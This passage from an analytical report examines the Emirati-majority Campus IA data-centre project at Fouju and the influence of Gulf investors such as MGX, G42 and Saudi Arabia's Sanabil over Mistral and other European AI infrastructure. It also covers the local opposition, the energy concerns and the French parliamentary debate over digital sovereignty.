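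French law didn't require the developers to hold the 2025 consultation, but they asked the national commission for public debate to oversee it. The commission appointed two independent observers, whose report, *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), is the best record of the arguments. The report describes turnout as moderate, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. Participants largely agreed that France needed digital sovereignty and AI skills. They disagreed about whether a campus with foreign majority owners would provide them, and some feared that an AI bubble would leave the site without operators. Some asked for a national moratorium on data centres.

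Electricity was one of the main concerns. GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, a petition by the regional branch of the environmental federation France Nature Environnement, compares the campus's consumption to the output of a nuclear power plant. A single large reactor would be a more accurate comparison, as most French plants have several. The developers, like Macron, pointed to France's net electricity exports, which were 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and added that RTE saw no serious supply problem. Running at its full 1.4 GW all year, the campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours, or 14% of those exports. The developers' answer is convincing for one campus, but less so for all the projects seeking a grid connection. Arnaud Caudoux, Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, told the parliamentary inquiry that RTE had received connection requests for 80 GW, more than France's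 nuclear plants can produce. He added that most of these projects would never happen.

The developers' other answers vary in firmness:

- **Water:** Sommelet said they had promised not to draw on groundwater or consume any outside water.
- **Waste heat:** They named a planned prison, greenhouses, public buildings and the Melun heating network as possible users, but had not yet studied whether this was feasible.
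- **Noise and fumes:** They said that backup generators would run only during short tests and power cuts, with particle filters and renewable fuel. They left detailed noise figures for a later study.
- **Landscape:** They limited the buildings to 20 metres in height and promised that at least a fifth of the site would be green space, with trees around the edge.
- **Farmland and wildlife:** They argued that planners had already set the land aside for business, and that an earlier warehouse project would have brought more lorries. According to Sommelet, they enlarged the site after finding that birds nested there.
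- **Jobs:** They forecast several hundred permanent jobs on the site, more than 1,000 indirect ones and up to 1,000 workers during construction.

Other companies will own or run many of the data centres, which complicates several of these promises. When asked about environmental standards, Sommelet said he could not name any because Campus IA would settle them case by case with each developer. Durand and Gillard asked for more detail on noise, water, energy, backup fuel and public health, and for a committee to check that the developers kept their commitments.

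Opponents went to court after the permits were issued. On 9 October 2026, Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), a column hostile to them, counted four new legal challenges, bringing the total to five. Two weeks later, Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données* put the total at six. Residents were still organising against the campus in November, according to Celnik's *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)* (2026). In France such a challenge doesn't normally stop construction unless a judge suspends the permit, but it can delay the money, because banks often prefer to wait until a permit is safe from appeal before they lend.

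## How much influence does Gulf capital have over European AI?

Gulf investors have little influence over Mistral, the most valuable AI start-up in Europe, and rather more over the data centres that it and its competitors plan to use. An investor can gain influence over AI in four ways:

- It can buy shares in a developer, which may bring votes or a board seat.
- It can own data centres, and so choose the tenants and set the rent.
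- It can supply compute, by running the chips and deciding who rents them.
- It can bring in customers, until the developer can't afford to lose them.

### Shares in Mistral

On 9 July, seven weeks after the G42 partnership, Bloomberg Law's *Mistral in Talks With MGX, Others to Raise Up to $1 Billion* (2025) reported preliminary talks to sell shares to several investors, including MGX, and separate negotiations for loans from French lenders. On 1 August, the Financial Times put the valuation at $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Mistral in talks with VC firms, MGX to raise funds* (2025). Both reports relied on unnamed sources. At that valuation, $1 billion would have bought 9% or 10% of Mistral. MGX would have shared that stake with the other investors, leaving it far from control of the company.

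MGX was not among the investors when Mistral completed the round in September. ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B* lists seven other participants, none of them from the Gulf. Neither side has publicly explained why MGX stayed out. The reason may simply be that ASML's investment left only €400 million for everyone else.

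ASML's terms give some idea of the influence MGX could have hoped for at Mistral. ASML became the largest shareholder with 11%, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, a gem co-founded by two X graduates* (2025). In return it got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee and "an advisory role", while the founders kept majority control, AFP reported in TRENDS MENA's *Mistral cements AI lead in Europe with cash infusion*. A smaller investor would probably have got less influence.

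A year later Mistral raised €3 billion more. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists Samsung as the lead investor, with the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. Advent, BlackRock and the state of Luxembourg invested for the first time, and seventeen existing investors put in more. Again, no Gulf fund took part. The round sizes in the table come from Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm.

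| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor | Gulf state fund named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | €600 million | About €6 billion | General Catalyst | Sanabil (Saudi Arabia) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML | None |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung | None |

Saudi Arabia, not the UAE, is the Gulf state that bought into Mistral. Legal IT Insider's *Year-old LLM vendor Mistral AI raises £510m Series B* lists Sanabil Investments among the investors in Mistral's June 2024 round. Sanabil belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund that later set up HUMAIN. More than twenty investors shared about a tenth of the company in that round, so Sanabil's stake was probably very small. The later lists cover only investors who put in new money, so Sanabil may still have its shares.

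Gulf money could also have come in indirectly. BlackRock, Advent and PSG invest on behalf of clients they rarely name, some of which may be Gulf funds. But such clients don't normally get a say in the companies their money goes to.

### MGX's stakes in American developers

MGX has bought shares in three of Mistral's American competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Petitjean, who cites financial databases. The Anthropic stake is the best documented. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX co-led the company's funding round in February 2026. MGX was then aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, so it could have afforded a large part of Mistral, which was valued at about $24 billion that September.

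MGX clearly had the money to invest in Mistral, but it may have judged the American companies to be better investments, or Mistral may have preferred industrial shareholders that would also use its models. Samsung, for example, plans to use them to improve its chip manufacturing, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). The same article puts Anthropic's fundraising in 2026 at around $100 billion by early September, nearly thirty times what Mistral had just raised.

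These stakes don't give MGX control of the American developers either, but MGX profits when these competitors of Mistral do well, and it has no known shares in Mistral. This matters at Fouju, where MGX is the majority owner of a site that Mistral wants to use.

### Data centres and compute

Campus IA has far more requests for space than it can meet, so it can choose its tenants. MGX could in principle favour companies it has invested in. There is no evidence that it has done so, and Mistral has already secured up to 200 MW. How well this protects Mistral depends on a contract that neither side has published.

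For now Mistral has other sources of compute. It is building its own data centres, and much of the money is borrowed. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Mistral AI Raise?* lists seven lenders behind $830 million of debt in 2026: five French banks, Japan's MUFG and Britain's HSBC. Mistral also sells compute. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on its computing infrastructure in Europe, according to The French Tech Journal. MGX's influence could grow after 2028 if Mistral runs much of its work at Fouju, since finding another 200 MW with a grid connection could take years.

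### Customers

G42 promised in May 2025 only to explore promoting Mistral's products, and no shared customer has appeared. Mistral meanwhile found customers by itself, and had more than 125 corporate clients in 20 countries by September 2026, including Airbus and HSBC. Its chief executive said that growth was strongest in Asia and North America, and that he expected annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current contracts) to reach $1 billion by the end of the year.

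HUMAIN could become a more important customer, depending on who pays whom in its deal with Mistral. If HUMAIN paid €300 million over three years, that would be €100 million a year, a little over a tenth of Mistral's expected revenue. Mistral could survive without that money, but would be reluctant to offend HUMAIN's owner. Saudi Arabia may therefore gain more influence over Mistral than Abu Dhabi has, even though the UAE's agreements with France attracted far more attention.

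### G42's other projects in Europe

G42 also invests in Europe independently of Mistral and of MGX's shareholding at Fouju. G42 (2025) announced an investment in Grenoble on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. Core42 would install chips from the American company AMD in a data centre belonging to DataOne, a hosting company, and rent out the computing power. G42 called this "one of France's most powerful AI compute facilities". DCD's *G42 and DataOne to establish AI data center in France* reported that G42 had disclosed neither the sum nor the capacity, and that the site was due to be fully operational by mid-2025.

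An April 2026 update to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of companies that rent out AI chips, describes Core42's Grenoble site as "small". Petitjean writes that the wider project could eventually reach 1 GW across several sites. If it did, G42 would have a large business supplying compute in France.

In 2026 G42 turned to winning customers, and on 3 June it signed a memorandum with Santander, the Spanish bank. The memorandum covers AI advice on savings for the bank's customers and a "banking intelligence layer" across its operations. Inception would provide its platform for AI agents. Presight, a data-analytics company in which G42 is the majority shareholder, would work on an agent that uses information about each customer to act for them within limits they set. Santander (2026) said that each project would need a separate binding agreement. If the bank builds its services on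 Inception's platform, replacing it later would be expensive, which would give G42 more lasting influence than a small shareholding.

The Greek agreements of 22 October go further into government. According to Yovchev (2026), in *G42 in Greece*, G42 and five of its companies signed memoranda on four subjects:

- Khazna and Core42 will explore building an "AI factory", a data centre with AI services, with the Greek energy company Copelouzos.
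- Inception will explore AI agents for ministries and schools, including tools to support cabinet meetings and to track the government's priorities.
- Presight will explore analysing city data for public safety, starting with demonstrations on waste collection and water networks.
- M42, the healthcare company, will work with a research park in Athens on population genomics and on connecting collections of biological samples.

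G42 said it would follow EU rules and standards, and Presight's demonstrations will use only synthetic and public data.

G42 also has an indirect stake in AMI Labs, the French developer with which it signed a memorandum in October 2026. AMI works on "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. A $100 million fund set up by Presight, a G42 company, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm Shorooq invested in AMI's $1.03 billion round, according to Middle East AI News' *Yann LeCun’s AMI joins Presight–Shorooq $100m AI fund*. The round valued AMI at about $3.5 billion before the new money. Even if the whole fund had gone into AMI, it would have bought only about 2%, and the fund has five other investments. TradeArabia reported that Analog, another G42 company, has also signed a memorandum with AMI. G42 therefore has financial and commercial links with AMI, while its only known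 link with Mistral is commercial.

Most of these plans are still memoranda. G42 could gain real influence over how a European bank or ministry uses AI, but nobody has yet announced a working system from the Spanish or Greek agreements.

### The Emirati share of French data centres

In February 2025 the Emirati campus was the largest single item in Macron's €109 billion. By June 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank had overtaken it. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, separated the firm promises at that year's summit from the conditional ones:

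| Investor | Announced in June 2026 | Of which new and firm |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Up to €75 billion for 5 GW | €45 billion for 3.1 GW by 2031 |
| Brookfield | €30 billion | €10 billion is new; not described as firm |
| MGX and Bpifrance | About €7.5 billion for a second site | Not described as firm |

The summit's total was €93 billion, so MGX and Bpifrance together accounted for about 8% of it. Capacity is a better measure than money because some of these sums include chips and others probably don't. SoftBank's first phase would have more than twice the capacity of the whole Fouju site, at roughly €15 billion per gigawatt compared with Fouju's €36 billion or so per gigawatt. If these projects are all built, MGX will be one of several large foreign owners of French data centres, and will have little power over the market beyond its strong position at its own sites.

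### Does Campus IA make France more sovereign?

The government and Bpifrance mostly use "sovereignty" to mean that the computers are in France and under French law. Their critics want French or European companies to own the computers and to be the main users.

Bpifrance's main defence is that France needed the money. Arnaud Caudoux told the Assemblée nationale's inquiry that the state could not have financed the whole project. Bpifrance invests about €5 billion a year in shares of French companies of every kind, so a €50 billion campus would take ten years of that budget. The land, buildings and power alone, at perhaps €14 billion, would take almost three years. Caudoux would have preferred entirely French capital, but considered the deal a fair compromise, much like letting a foreign investor into an airport or a motorway.

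This explains France's need for outside investors better than its decision to give one of them a majority. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, asked whether anyone had approached European companies such as SAP. Caudoux's colleague Thierry Sommelet answered that they had actively looked for customers but not for other investors. SoftBank and Brookfield have since shown that MGX was not the only possible source of foreign money, though neither is European.

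Sommelet also argued that MGX brings expertise and contacts with most of the leading AI companies. Its investments make this plausible, but the same contacts make American tenants more likely. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, objected that public money was helping to build data centres for Emirati and American companies to run American AI services. Latombe added that France was letting competitors benefit from its cheap, low-carbon nuclear power, one of the few advantages it had left.

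Caudoux replied that sharing the site with large foreign customers makes it affordable to build, and that European developers could then train and run their models at home instead of sending their data abroad. His argument holds only if European developers get space. When Chatelain asked what guaranteed this, Sommelet said that no tenant had yet signed and that he could not promise Europeans better terms. Mistral secured its capacity less than six weeks later, which partly answers her question, but no other European developer is known to have done so.

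#### Whose law applies?

Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing member of parliament for the area near Fouju, asked the government in January 2026 how it would keep control of data at the site. A minister replied that hosting data in France brings it under European law, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Centre de données à Fouju*. He didn't respond to the criticism of foreign ownership.

The minister was right that European law would apply, but other laws may apply too. Latombe pointed out to Bpifrance that the American CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies, wherever the servers are. An American tenant at Fouju would face demands under both legal systems. Sommelet conceded that a French location gives some physical protection but doesn't make data inviolable. The "virtual data embassies" in the framework agreement could also put some data in France under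 Emirati law.

Saint-Martin's own case had weak points. He said the Emirati fund was financing the campus with €50 billion, but that is the estimated total cost for all investors and tenants. He also called Mistral French only "on paper" because of its shareholders. Much of its capital is foreign, but its founders had kept majority control four months earlier.

#### Who controls the company?

MGX's majority would matter less if Bpifrance had strong rights as a minority shareholder. Bpifrance says its task is to keep the headquarters in France, attract French and European developers, and direct some of the proceeds to research and training. It has negotiated for research to receive part of the project's returns, as money or cheaper computing time. The first result is an agreement with École Polytechnique to fund doctoral theses.

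The confidential shareholders' agreement determines what Bpifrance could do if MGX ignored these aims, and Sommelet said only that he might answer questions about it in writing. When Latombe asked how sensitive doctoral research would be kept safe from shareholders, Sommelet had no precise answer. He said that Bpifrance would look at each case and that the company deals mostly in land.

Thibaud Desfossés, the MGX executive who runs Campus IA, has promised that the site "will be an essential pillar of France's digital and technological sovereignty", but the company has not published the terms that would support this promise. MGX could delay the project or choose tenants that France dislikes. It would struggle to take the infrastructure away, though, because it can't move a data centre out of the country and depends on France for permits and power.

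#### American chips

Latombe also asked why Bpifrance was helping to create demand for Nvidia's chips instead of backing European ones. Sommelet answered that the only real alternative to Nvidia was AMD, which is also American. Campus IA had discussed other chips with Google and Amazon, but these would be American too. Bpifrance does manage an investment in the French chip designer SiPearl, but Caudoux considered it very risky to compete directly with Nvidia.

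This dependence has little to do with Gulf money, since a wholly French owner would have had to buy the same chips. But the Emirati investors may be closer to Washington than a European owner would be. Petitjean notes that MGX is a partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and that it made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company. He sees this as a way of winning favour at the White House. These ties don't show that Washington would have any say over Fouju, but a company that depends on American goodwill at home might find it hard to resist American pressure in France.

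### Security concerns about G42

The most serious allegations concern G42 and its leaders rather than Campus IA. Petitjean writes that Peng Xiao used to run DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company linked to the Emirati security services. He connects DarkMatter with Project Raven, which spied on foreign governments, dissidents and human rights activists, and writes that Sheikh Tahnoon was directly involved in it. He also links G42 to ToTok, a messaging app at the centre of a surveillance scandal.

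Petitjean is a critic of the project and gives little evidence of his own for these claims, most of which are about what G42's leaders did in earlier jobs. The claims give governments reason to ask questions before giving G42 sensitive data, but they don't show that G42 has spied on anyone in Europe. Petitjean doesn't mention asking G42 for a response.

Petitjean's account of G42's links with China includes work with Sinopharm on a Covid-19 vaccine and investments in JD.com and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He also writes that members of Congress put G42 on a list of companies subject to export controls. This is almost certainly wrong, because the Commerce Department keeps that list. He was probably referring to January 2024, when the chairman of a House committee asked the department to consider adding G42.

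The American government has since become more willing to work with the UAE and G42. In May 2025 it agreed a framework with the UAE for protecting AI models, chips and data, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. It later approved exports of advanced chips to G42, which presents this as a sign of trust. In January 2026 G42 also publicised praise from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who called it a critical partner. The approval is stronger evidence of trust than the praise, because officials had to accept the risk that chips or technology would reach China. But the Trump administration also wanted to sell American chips, and an export licence doesn't test how a company treats personal data.

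For Europeans, the surveillance concerns are therefore more relevant to G42's newer agreements than to Fouju, where G42 owns no shares in Campus IA. Even a data centre's owner doesn't normally see what its tenants compute. Presight's work on public safety in Greek cities, M42's work on genetic data and the planned assistant for Santander's customers could all involve personal information. G42 has promised to follow European rules in Greece, and Santander has made any project conditional on compliance with data-protection law. Regulators can check compliance only once the companies sign binding contracts and start using real data.
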